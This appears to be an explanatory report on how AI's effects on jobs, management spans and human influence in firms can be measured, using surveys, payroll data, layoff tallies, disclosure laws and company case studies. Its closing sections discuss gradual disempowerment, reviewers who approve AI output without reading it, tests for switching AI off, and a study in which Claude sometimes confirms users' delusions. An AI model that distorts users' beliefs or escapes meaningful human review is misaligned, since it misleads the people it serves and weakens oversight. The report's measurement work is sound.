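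In one of Ide and Talamàs's numerical examples, a question takes half a manager's time, people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and basic AI can solve 42.5% of problems. Before AI, the most knowledgeable manager has about 8.5 workers, all of them knowledgeable. Afterward, the same manager has about 3.5 AI agents, which need help more often. They count human and AI workers alike, but a personnel database would show this manager's span falling from eight or nine to zero.

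Their agents know less than the best people but don't mislead anyone. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, add that AI makes mistakes that look like correct answers, so someone who knows the subject has to spend time checking. They model AI that either automates or assists the work of either workers or experts. In all four cases, the span of control first narrows as AI improves and widens only later. When AI automates workers' tasks, for instance, the company soon needs fewer workers but about as many experts. They warn that removing managers early may create bottlenecks when checking matters most.

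The accounts department could easily have gone through the first stage. Suppose four of its original 40 employees were supervisors, with nine clerks each. If the ten who left were all clerks, the four supervisors now have 26 clerks, or 6.5 each. The span has fallen by more than a quarter in a department where AI does 40% of the work.

These theories are about who answers questions, and they leave out much of what managers do, such as settling disputes and deciding on pay. They still show that neither a wider nor a narrower span always means the same thing.

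### Three measurements of team size

The most quoted figure comes from the polling company Gallup. Harter's *Span of Control* reports that US managers had an average of 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and nearly 50% more than in 2013. But the median has stayed at five or six. Most of the latest rise came from a two-percentage-point increase in the share of teams with 25 or more people. If 2% of managers went from teams of 10 to teams of 50, the average would rise by 0.8, two-thirds of the actual increase, even if nothing changed for the other 98%.

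Payroll records from larger companies show a different pattern. In *Are teams getting bigger?*, Hanowell used ADP data on more than 300,000 people at companies with at least 250 employees, from January 2019 to May 2025. He defined a team as everyone who reports to a given manager, and counted people who joined or left during a month only for the part they worked. Average team size fell from 7.4 to 6.9 early in the pandemic and has since returned to about 97% of its original level. In the technology industry, where executives talk most about removing managers, it fell from 6.6 to 5.3. That decline began in 2020, well before ChatGPT, so it isn't clear evidence of the narrowing that Xu and colleagues predict.

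At small firms, on the other hand, managers' share of staff has fallen sharply. In *The Manager Mass Exodus*, Terrazas (2025) followed 8,500 businesses with 2 to 500 employees that used the payroll company Gusto from January 2019 to September 2024, counting anyone with at least one direct report as a manager. Managers fell from just under 25% of staff to 15%, and the number of other employees per manager rose from about 3 to nearly 6.

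| Source | Whom it covers | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harter (Gallup) | US managers of all kinds, by survey | Direct reports per manager | 10.9 in 2024, 12.1 in 2025; median unchanged |
| Hanowell (ADP) | Companies with 250 or more staff | Direct reports per manager | Slightly below its 2019 level in May 2025 |
| Terrazas (Gusto) | Firms with 2 to 500 staff | Non-managers per manager | About 3 in 2019, nearly 6 in 2024 |

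The three results can all be correct, since they cover different employers and years. The Gusto data are rough evidence against AI as the cause, because the number of employees per manager rose most in fields such as transportation, warehousing, education and health, rather than in offices, where people use AI most. Trade, information and professional services added less than one employee per manager in five years. The payroll data end before most companies began using agents, so they can't rule out a later effect.

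More recent evidence comes from opinion surveys. *Managers face heavier workloads as AI adds pressure* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey of 521 business and personnel leaders in the United States and Britain by Betterworks, which sells performance management software. Of these, 47% said that managers had larger teams than three years earlier. Such answers don't show how much larger the teams are or why they grew.

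### Counting managers instead of their teams

Sources disagree about whether the number of managers is falling. The software vendor Rhythms cites a Live Data Technologies analysis in which the number of managers fell by 6.1% between May 2022 and May 2025, and Revelio data in which postings for middle managers were 42% below their April 2022 peak. The fall in postings is less striking because the job openings rate for the whole economy also nearly halved from its peak in spring 2022. Fast Company Middle East reports that the economist Gad Levanon found management jobs were still growing in two years of government data.

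Much of the disagreement is probably about who counts as a manager. Harter cites official figures of roughly one manager for every 11.5 employees, or about 8% of the workforce. Managers make up 15% of the workforce in Gusto's small firms. For October 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts 19.5% of workers in "management, business, and financial operations occupations", but that category includes accountants and analysts who may not supervise anyone.

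Job titles also change while the work stays the same. Business Report's *Where did all the supervisors go?* describes an analysis of census data in which the number of white-collar management jobs kept growing while the number of foremen and team leaders fell from a peak around 2000. Employers had renamed many supervisors "managers", often with no real change in pay or duties, to make the jobs more attractive or to exempt them from overtime rules. This renaming can hide real flattening in statistics based on titles. Records of who reports to whom avoid the problem, but the Census Bureau's linked wage records don't include that information.

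### Reasons for flattening other than AI

Cost is the best-supported explanation. In the Gusto data, the ratio began to climb faster in early 2023, when inflation and high interest rates had companies looking for savings. Managers earn about $3,460 a month more than the people who report to them. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) adds that large technology companies seem to be cutting managers to save money while they spend huge sums on AI. In that case, AI spending would be a cause of the flattening even if AI did none of the managers' work.

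Companies also copy one another. *Corporate America Is Restructuring It's Leadership*, from The Wealth Advisor, credits Meta with setting the tone for others. Consultants encourage the trend. *McKinsey Urges Firms to Cut Management Layers for AI Efficiency* (Sharma, 2026) reports a senior McKinsey partner's argument that most organizations have two or three too many levels of management and that AI agents let leaders handle broader teams. An executive who takes this advice may remove a layer and sincerely cite AI as the reason, even though no agent has taken over the layer's work yet.

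In Gallup's survey, 97% of managers also did work of their own, such as serving customers or writing code, and it took up a median of 40% of their time. In the formula, a manager with only 60% of the day for questions can support 6 workers instead of 10. If AI took over all of that manager's own work, the span could rise from 6 to 10 even though AI did none of the managing. The reverse may also be happening in ADP's data. Hanowell suggests that some employers have cut other staff and passed the extra work to managers, which makes teams smaller.

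A company can also widen spans without freeing any time. If a manager's team grows from 10 to 20 and neither *F* nor *h* changes, the team's questions would take two days to answer for every day worked, so many would go unanswered. Fortune (2026) argues that mentoring tends to suffer first when a boss has 12 people instead of six. There are signs of such overload in a survey of more than 16,000 workers in 11 countries by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, in which 55% of those in management posts reported exhaustion and 39% of employees said a shortage of managers left them disoriented (InternetUA, *Компанії масово скорочують керівників через ШІ*, 2026). Such complaints would probably be less common if AI were doing most of the missing managers' work.

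To separate these causes, researchers would need to study reporting lines at companies that adopted AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their costs, much as Raymond and Dillon did for programmers' hiring. The nearest evidence predates generative AI. TechTarget's *New study reveals how AI will change future workplaces* describes research on millions of job advertisements and résumés that found firms using AI became flatter and employed a larger share of junior staff. Today's AI seems to reduce junior hiring, so that result may no longer apply. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) warns against treating reports of flattening as evidence that AI eliminated management jobs, since growth, restructuring and the economy also change the number of layers.

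### Gartner's forecast for 2026

In October 2024 the research firm Gartner (2024) predicted that, through 2026, 20% of organizations would use AI to flatten their structure, "eliminating more than half of current middle management positions". Gartner expected AI to take over scheduling, reporting and performance monitoring. If these organizations were of average size, the economy would lose more than 10% of its middle management positions.

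With less than a month of 2026 left, nothing on that scale has appeared. Nobody has counted the organizations directly, but only 14% of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said that AI had reduced their total employment at all (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*). A company could halve its middle management and keep total employment steady by hiring other people, but few are likely to have done so. In October 2026, 38% of 775 leaders surveyed by the Conference Board, a business research group, still only expected to have fewer middle managers (Tilo, 2026, *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?*).

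Gartner's forecast was more accurate about the direction of change than about the numbers. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* that about 41% of employees told Korn Ferry their company had trimmed management layers in the previous year. But a company that removed one manager out of fifty would count, and several respondents may work for the same company. Gartner also predicted that managers would feel overwhelmed by extra direct reports and that junior staff would lose chances to develop, and both warnings have proved more accurate than its numbers.

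### Why flattening usually comes with layoffs

A company can cut clerks gradually by leaving posts empty while the remaining clerks share the work. Removing a layer of management gradually is harder, because everyone below it needs a new boss. If a company has 20 regional managers and waits for them to resign, it may have two layers in some regions and three in others for years. It is simpler to redraw the whole organization chart on one day and dismiss the people who no longer have a place on it.

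Large companies have tended to widen spans of control by cutting managers. When Microsoft laid off thousands of people in 2025, one of its aims was to reduce management layers. The Wealth Advisor reports that Citi went from 13 layers to eight and that UPS cut 12,000 managerial jobs. In such cases the span widens when the layoffs take effect, so it gives no advance warning of them. Amazon did announce beforehand that it aimed to raise the ratio of workers to supervisors by 15%. But it could do that by removing 13% of supervisors or by hiring 15% more workers, so no one could tell from the target how many people would lose their jobs.

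Small firms are a partial exception. A Gusto economist told Axios that many of them gave a departing manager's team to another manager. This is attrition, which would widen the span of control without appearing in layoff figures. But in Gusto's own data, layoffs of managers tripled from early 2022, and Terrazas attributes most of the increase in span to cuts in managers' jobs.

### Should agents count?

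A programmer who directs five agents and no people has an official span of zero. Counting agents as a second kind of span would record work that doesn't appear in personnel files. It might also give earlier warning, because people can start directing agents long before anyone redraws an organization chart.

The number of agents is a poor measure of span of control, however, because the accounts department's AI system could count as one agent or two hundred, depending on whether it starts a new copy for each invoice. Garicano's formula suggests measuring how much of people's time the agents take up instead. Suppose an agent finishes 20 tasks a day and sends 10% of them back to a person, who spends six minutes on each. That takes 12 minutes a day, so someone with six hours to spare could direct 30 such agents. If each agent sent back only 5%, the same person could direct 60.

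The person could also reach 60 by spending three minutes on each case instead of six, perhaps by approving the results without reading them. The number of agents per person would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a company would have to record who is responsible for each agent, how often it asks for help, how long the person spends on each request, and how many mistakes a later check finds in the work that person approved. Anthropic's study of its own staff covered part of this by estimating the share of Claude sessions spent managing agents, but it didn't measure how carefully employees reviewed the agents' work. Companies could collect most of the rest from agent logs and personnel software they already have. Outsiders would also need companies to agree on what counts as one task, because a company could otherwise double its apparent span by splitting each task in two.

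## How far can companies' own statements and plans be believed?

A finance director who leaves ten accounting jobs unfilled knows the reason, which outsiders have to infer from payrolls and bills. Companies do explain such decisions to reporters, investors, survey researchers and governments. But each audience gives them a different reason to mention AI or leave it out, and they seldom face consequences for inaccurate statements.

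### What a false statement costs

| Kind of statement | What a company risks by misstating AI's role | Likely slant |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous interview or survey answer | Almost nothing | Guesswork |
| Public memo or press interview | Embarrassment | Toward ambitious plans |
| Earnings call | Lawsuits from investors, though US law shields many forecasts that come with warnings | Toward what investors want to hear |
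| Annual report to regulators | Lawsuits and penalties, with top executives certifying the report | Toward listing every possible risk |
| Legal layoff notice | Back pay for giving no notice, but little for naming the wrong cause | Toward saying nothing about AI |

Higher penalties make companies more careful, but careful statements can be uninformative. In its latest annual report, quoted in Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*, Oracle says its AI systems "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". That deserves more trust than a remark to a reporter, but it would be true whether AI accounted for 100 or 20,000 of the roughly 21,000 jobs Oracle cut in a year.

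Executives also change their account to suit the audience. In early 2024 the chief executive of the delivery company UPS said that AI and other new technologies had helped make possible the largest layoffs in its history. Fortune (2024) reported that a spokesperson later said AI was not replacing workers. Employees would have preferred this later statement, while the chief executive's would have appealed more to investors.

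### Challenger's count of AI job cuts

The best-known tally of employers' stated reasons for job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs. The tally draws on public statements and government filings, according to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Job cuts driven by AI may be underreported* (2025). AI first appeared among the reasons in May 2023, when employers attributed 3,900 cuts to it, according to Shin's *The A.I. job culling has already begun* (2023).

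US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026) and attributed 20,992 of them, or 28%, to AI (中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). From January through November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21% of all announced cuts, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Giella, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, 2026). Yet employers announced 41% fewer cuts of all kinds than a year earlier.

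The monthly figures vary widely. The table combines May figures from CME Group (2026), June figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) and running totals to July from Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Subtracting one running total from the next gives the rows for July and for August to October.

| 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
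|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33% |
| August to October | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

The count changed between August and November because it depends on when a few large companies announce their plans, not because AI stopped taking over work and then started again. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, had 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble's plan probably accounts for most of the November cuts in both the industry and the state, and perhaps for most of the AI total as well.

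A reduction of 20% to 30% over four years is only 5% to 9% a year. Ordinary attrition could account for that, so Procter & Gamble might carry out much of the plan without dismissing anyone. Challenger's figures, often described as layoffs, can include announced gradual reductions of this kind, which layoff statistics miss.

Challenger's figures are also small compared with total layoffs. If about 160 million people have jobs, the official layoff rate of 1% a month means roughly 1.6 million layoffs and discharges a month. Over 11 months, the cuts attributed to AI equal less than 1% of all layoffs and discharges, and Challenger's whole count equals about 4%.

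The Economist estimated in September 2026 that AI had created more US jobs than the layoffs attributed to it. That is a low bar, because by Challenger's count employers attributed fewer than 194,000 cuts to AI between 2023 and the end of October 2026, or about one job in 800. The comparison leaves out posts that employers never filled. If AI had created 300,000 jobs while employers quietly left 500,000 posts empty, the comparison would still show a net gain in jobs.

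### Blaming AI and avoiding the word

Challenger records the reason an employer gives and does not investigate whether it is true, as Human Resources Director points out. Its counts therefore depend heavily on employers' wording. In the first half of 2025, employers attributed about 20,000 cuts to technology, but only 75 of them explicitly to AI. By the end of September, the AI category had reached 17,375, with another 20,219 under "technological update", according to Tech.co's *7,000 Jobs Lost Last Month Were 'Specifically' Due to AI* (2025). AI systems improved that summer, but not enough to explain a 200-fold increase, so much of it must reflect which companies announced cuts and how they described them.

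An employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. A company that hired too many people in 2021 or lost customers looks better if it presents the cuts as forward-looking. Coinbase's layoffs during the cryptocurrency slump may be an example. Elena Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, told the publication Human Resources Director that labor data show no mass replacement of workers by AI. The article suggests asking whether a company can name the work that AI will change, because otherwise its plan looks much like ordinary cost cutting.

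A company may also leave AI out of its explanation for job cuts to avoid bad publicity or a dispute with a union, or to keep the goodwill of staff who still have to make the new system work. It may also not know how much AI contributed. If a bank buys an AI system, loses a large client and dismisses 100 people in the same quarter, it could truthfully attribute the cuts to either the AI system or the lost client.

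These errors do not cancel out predictably. To correct the total, analysts would have to know how many of the 142,393 cuts had other causes and how many of the remaining 550,000 involved AI.

### New York's checkbox

New York tried to get better answers by asking employers on a legal form. Since March 2025, employers filing a layoff notice in the state have been asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and those who tick the box must name the technology. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) had warned two months earlier that employers might be reluctant to admit that technology played a part.

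In the first year, no employer ticked the box on New York's WARN notices linking layoffs to AI or automation. The state received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) reports that the employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had discussed adopting AI.

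How surprising this is depends on how many employers should have answered yes. The chance of finding none among 162 would be about one in 4,000 if AI had contributed at one employer in 20, but about one in five if it had contributed at only one in 100. Challenger attributed just under 5% of announced cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, but a few large employers made most of those cuts, so AI probably contributed at a smaller share of employers.

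Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in a 2025 memo that efficiency gains from AI would reduce the company's corporate workforce. That October, he told investors that the latest layoffs were about culture and were not really driven by AI, at least not yet. Both statements could be honest, because a company can expect to need fewer people in a few years without AI being the cause of its current layoffs.

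Still, employers can easily avoid disclosing AI's role on the form. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) explains that New York never changed the underlying law, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer the question. It is also unclear what counts as automation, or whether AI must be the only cause. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Employers have little to lose by leaving it blank, so a year of blank boxes is weak evidence that AI caused no layoffs.

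Other states are copying the idea. A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 requires employers to address any connection to AI in their layoff notices. California's governor signed a similar law on 30 September 2026, and employers must comply from July 2027. California will publish quarterly totals. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the law does not change the size thresholds or penalties for layoff notices. None of these rules covers jobs that employers leave unfilled.

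### Bills that would count unfilled posts

New York's legislature has passed a bill that goes further. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), known as the AI Labor Information Act, would require every publicly traded company in the state and every business with more than 50 employees to report each March on the previous year. They would estimate how many employees AI had displaced, how many people they had hired because of AI, and how many "positions previously filled" they had decided not to fill, wholly or partly because of AI. They would also describe how often they used AI and how people oversaw it.

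The Senate passed the bill 38 to 22 and the Assembly passed it 105 to 35, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reports that lawmakers were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to act on it in early September.

Under the New York bill, the manufacturer would have to report the ten posts it left empty, but not the two it dropped from the budget, since nobody had ever filled them. Its report would probably also leave out the ten agency workers, because they were not its employees, and so include 10 of the 22 lost or canceled places.

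The figures would come too late for an early warning. The labor department would have 120 days after the March deadline to publish totals by industry, region and business size, so a decision made in January might not appear until June of the following year. The totals would still let researchers check faster indicators such as job postings.

A business that files no report could pay up to $500 a day, but it would first have 90 days to comply. The bill sets no separate penalty for a bad estimate. Senator George Borrello, who voted against it, asked how anyone would know that AI was the cause, for instance when a business uses ChatGPT to write an advertisement instead of hiring someone. His objection is a good one, because two honest managers could report zero and ten for the same department if they interpreted "in part" differently.

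Congress is considering a national version. Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Mark Warner (Democrat) introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in November 2025, and it went to committee. Three House members introduced a companion bill in June 2026. The Senate bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report every quarter on layoffs, hiring and retraining due to AI, and on jobs left unfilled because of automation, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI. These reports could be useful for forecasting. The bill had not reached a floor vote by late April, and Giella still listed it as pending in December.

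### What executives expected and later reported

Survey answers are under less pressure than public statements, because respondents gain little by impressing a researcher, but respondents can still forecast badly. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, *The State of AI*, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organization's workforce by at least 3% over the next year, while 13% expected growth on that scale. Rike and Buchanan reported that 14% of respondents to the 2026 survey said AI had reduced total employment.

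If the two groups of respondents were alike, most of the expected reductions did not happen. Even if everyone in the 14% had predicted their reduction, 18 of every 32 predictions would have been wrong. The actual share of wrong predictions could be higher, because some of the 14% may not have expected a reduction and because the earlier question counted only reductions of at least 3%.

This is only a rough test. McKinsey did not follow the same organizations from one year to the next, so a change in who answered could explain part of the gap. Respondents also had to estimate how many people they would have employed without AI. And even if AI took over work as a company predicted, the company may have misjudged its staff numbers because it grew faster than expected.

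Better evidence comes from *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and other academic and central bank economists. They surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, using samples designed to represent each country's firms. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

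The executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years. On average, they forecast that it would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7%. These forecasts are consistent, because companies need fewer workers when output grows more slowly than productivity. The team also surveyed employees separately, and they expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

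A fall of 0.7% over three years would be about 1.1 million jobs in an economy with 160 million. Companies could make that reduction through attrition alone. McKinsey's respondents expected too much too soon, so there is reason to doubt that these reductions will happen on schedule. But AI has improved so quickly that past errors in executives' forecasts may not be a good guide to future ones.

### Three companies and their later headcounts

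IBM was among the first large companies to announce a hiring pause because of AI. In May 2023 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that IBM would slow or suspend hiring for back-office jobs, such as those in human resources. About 26,000 people held these jobs, and Krishna said he could easily see AI and automation replacing 30% of them, or 7,800, within five years. The number of jobs would have to fall by about 7% a year, which could happen through attrition.

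Two years later, Krishna told the Wall Street Journal that AI had replaced the work of a couple of hundred personnel staff. That was less than 3% of the 7,800 after 40% of the time had passed, though other back-office departments may also have shrunk. He also said IBM's total employment had risen because the savings paid for more programmers and salespeople. But the company's annual reports show employment falling from about 288,000 at the end of 2022 to 282,000 a year later and 270,000 at the end of 2024.

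The decline doesn't show that IBM carried out its original plan either. IBM's totals don't list back-office staff separately, and some of the cuts had other causes, including 3,900 in early 2023 that came after IBM sold or spun off parts of the business. Outsiders can therefore check what IBM says about its total headcount but not its claim about AI.

Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish payments company Klarna, said in December 2024 that it had stopped hiring about a year earlier and was shrinking by around 20% a year through attrition. Staff numbers fell from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 2,907 by November 2025. If Klarna had kept its size through 2023 and then replaced nobody, attrition at that rate would have left about 3,600. The actual number was about 700 lower, most likely because hiring had already slowed in 2023. The freeze was also less complete than it sounded,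 since reporters found dozens of jobs advertised on Klarna's website.

Klarna's claims about customer support are harder to check. In early 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, but outside contractors employed most of its support agents, so the claim could not be checked against Klarna's own headcount. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski conceded that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and said that Klarna would recruit people so that customers could always reach a human. The admission is believable because it was awkward for a company preparing to sell shares. Klarna brought some people back into support without reversing the wider change, although many people took the admission to mean that the AI strategy had failed. Total staff numbers kept falling, and by November Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

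In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, a Canadian company that makes software for online shops, published a memo requiring teams to show why AI could not do the work before they asked for more staff. This is a direct instruction to absorb work without layoffs, and it affects jobs that would never be advertised.

Shopify's headcount had stopped growing before the rule, so it can't show what the rule achieved. The company had about 8,300 employees at the end of 2023 and 8,100 a year later, while its revenue rose by 26%. Lütke may have written down what managers were already doing. Even with the rule, Shopify planned to take on about 1,000 interns in 2025, when other technology companies were hiring fewer beginners. The number of requests for staff that teams made, and the number that managers refused because of AI, would be a far better test than total headcount.

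## Do these measures show a loss of human influence, or only less hiring?

Even an accurate headcount doesn't show who makes a company's decisions. Suppose two hypothetical offices have 20 employees each. In a bank's loan office, AI gathers and summarizes documents, and attrition cuts the staff to 10, but a loan officer still decides every application. In an insurer's claims office, AI proposes a payment for each claim, and all 20 adjusters keep their jobs but approve whatever it proposes.

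Most of the measures described so far would detect the change at the loan office, which advertises fewer jobs, has a shrinking payroll, and is moving money from wages to software. The claims office spends more on AI than before, but its payroll and number of job advertisements haven't changed. A usage log would show that AI drafted the payments, but not whether an adjuster thought about them. Labor indicators therefore flag the loan office and miss the claims office, even though people have lost more influence at the claims office.

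Both offices matter to the argument about gradual disempowerment, in which people have influence because they deliberately steer institutions and because institutions need them. The bank now needs fewer loan officers, so a strike by them would hurt it less. The insurer still employs its adjusters, but they no longer steer it. Hiring data can show that an institution needs fewer people, but finding out whether people still steer it requires other records.

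### What a measure of influence has to capture

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that control depends on who holds it and at what level, and that people can lose it at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. The adjusters no longer control individual claims, but the insurer's directors may still control its payment policy.

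It also matters whether people could take control back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals and rules. It calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

An insurer with an excellent claims AI pays the right amounts whether or not its adjusters are paying attention, so good results are not evidence of human influence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) therefore requires a measure of human control to distinguish results people steered toward from results they got by luck. One existing measure, "empowerment", captures how much a person's choice of action can change what happens next. An adjuster who can approve or reject a payment has one bit of empowerment per claim, the amount of information in a yes-or-no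 choice. The adjuster still has that bit after approving 10,000 claims in a row, so an office also needs to record how people use their power to reject payments.

### AI's share of GDP

Kulveit and colleagues propose several economic measures, including AI's share of gross domestic product (GDP), the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. They want AI's share of GDP to be a category separate from labor and capital. Statisticians would have to record what AI systems produce, minus what those systems use up, across every industry.

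The closest existing estimate is in *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), which imagines that all AI activity takes place on an island that imports electricity and human labor and sells AI services to everyone else. In 2025, the US part of this island produced $110 billion of model training and $164 billion of AI services, and used $23 billion of electricity and labor. That leaves an "AI GDP" of about $250 billion, up from $42 billion in 2023. The 2025 figure is about 0.8% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy.

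For their estimate, Korinek and McKelvey make the rough assumptions that companies split their computing equally between training models and running them, and that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the computing. Their adjustment for quality affects the result much more. They calculate that the price of AI output at a given quality falls by 94% a year, so a dollar buys about 16 times as much as it did a year earlier. Valued at 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 was $31 trillion, about as much as the whole US economy produces. They acknowledge that this adjustment relies on benchmark scores, whose link to economic value is uncertain.

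Neither figure measures human influence. The income goes to companies that people own, and AI can do a large share of the work for a small share of the cost. In the third year, for example, AI accounts for about 16% of the hypothetical accounts department's costs but does 40% of its work.

Arora (2026), the director of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, promised experimental figures on the size of the AI economy during 2026, and ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* sets out a similar British project. Coyle and Poquiz write in *Making AI Count* that the 2025 revision of the international accounting rules introduces AI as a distinct asset. But an IMF presentation on the revision lists AI as a subcategory of computer software, which makes it a kind of capital, not the third category that Kulveit and colleagues want. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes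 an index that combines surveys with AI providers' usage data. It would show how widely people use AI, but not what they let it decide.

### Major decisions and unsupervised spending

To count the major decisions that AI makes, a company would first have to define "major", for example as any decision that needs approval from the board or a top executive. For each one, it would then record who or what drew up the options, which option the AI recommended, and which one people chose. Board minutes already record the choice, but seldom the source of the options. If AI narrows 200 possible suppliers to three and an executive picks one, the minutes record the decision as the executive's, even though AI ruled out the other 197.

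*The Agentic Economy* (2026) lists indicators that still need industry-level data, including the share of AI-assisted decisions that people review and how often people override or reverse them. New York's pending AI Labor Information Act would have companies describe how people oversee AI, but that is not the same as counting decisions. A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, aims to gather indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and government, but it can only display recorded data.

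Unsupervised AI spending is the money that AI systems commit without anyone's approval, which is different from the money an organization spends on AI. Suppose an accounts department handles 20,000 invoices a month, worth $20 million, and AI approves the 3,000 that meet the finance director's conditions for automatic approval. If those 3,000 average $400, AI approves 15% of the invoices but only 6% of the money. That 6% still comes to $14.4 million a year, 36 times what the department spends on AI.

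The company's payment system could supply this figure, because it has to record whether a person or a program released each payment. Auditors could check it, and banks could add up the totals if their customers labeled the payments. National accounts wouldn't help, since they record who received money and not who or what approved it. A high figure would have to be compared with a baseline from before AI, because shops have long let simple programs reorder stock and trading firms have long let algorithms buy shares.

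### Why a low rejection rate can mislead

The claims office could learn a good deal from its own records, starting with how often adjusters change or reject the AI's proposals. If adjusters reject only proposals that are wrong, the rejection rate is

*share of proposals that are wrong × share of wrong proposals that adjusters catch*

The same rate can therefore come from a good AI system with careful adjusters or from a bad one with careless adjusters.

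| Per 1,000 claims | Good AI, careful adjusters | Poor AI, careless adjusters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 180 |
| Share that adjusters catch | 90% | 10% |
| Rejections | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong payments that go through | 2 | 162 |

The insurer can distinguish the two by planting errors. It mixes 100 wrong proposals in with the real ones, counts how many the adjusters catch, and stops the rest before they are paid. If the adjusters catch 90, then 18 rejections among the real proposals imply about 20 real errors, but if they catch only 10, the same 18 rejections imply about 180. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will overstate how many real errors the adjusters catch. The insurer could also have a second adjuster settle a sample of claims without seeing the AI's proposals.

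Review times are easier to collect. If a claim takes six minutes to read and adjusters approve most claims in 30 seconds, they aren't reading those claims in full. But 30 seconds may be enough if the software highlights the one unusual item in a file. A better sign is whether adjusters slow down for difficult claims, because someone who approves everything without reading spends about the same time on each.

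Offices could also count the actions that AI takes without approval, but the total means little. If an agent reads 500 files without approval and makes one payment that a person approved, 99.8% of its actions had no approval. A better measure would count only actions that affect someone outside the system or are hard to undo, such as payments, messages to customers and deleted records.

### Switching the AI off

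An organization can find out how much it depends on AI by running a function without it for a day or a week. In the accounts department, 30 people working 160 hours a month could handle 12,000 invoices at the original pace of 24 minutes each, which would leave 8,000 unpaid. If they had lost practice and needed 30 minutes each, they could handle only 9,600. The test can therefore distinguish a shortage of people from a loss of skill if the company knows how fast its staff worked before.

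The two offices would fail this test for different reasons. The loan office has people who know how to judge an application, but too few of them to prepare all the files, and hiring can solve that within months. The claims office has enough people, but they may have forgotten how to value a claim. It might need to retrain its whole staff, possibly after the last person who could teach them well has retired.

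If a company can't work with its AI switched off, that doesn't prove people have lost influence, since most offices couldn't work without electricity either. It is more worrying if nobody is allowed to switch the AI off, or if switching it off for a test would lose the company so many customers that no manager dares to try.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Kulveit and colleagues also want developers to monitor how AI systems influence their users. Two of them worked with two Anthropic researchers on a large study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions don't fit their own values.

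A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. One AI model removed conversations with little relevance, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

- Reality distortion, for example when Claude confirms a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them.
- Value judgment distortion, when a user leaves moral judgments to Claude.
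- Action distortion, when a user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner, and appears to follow Claude's script.

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common severe rating, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe ratings each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chat to report their regrets.

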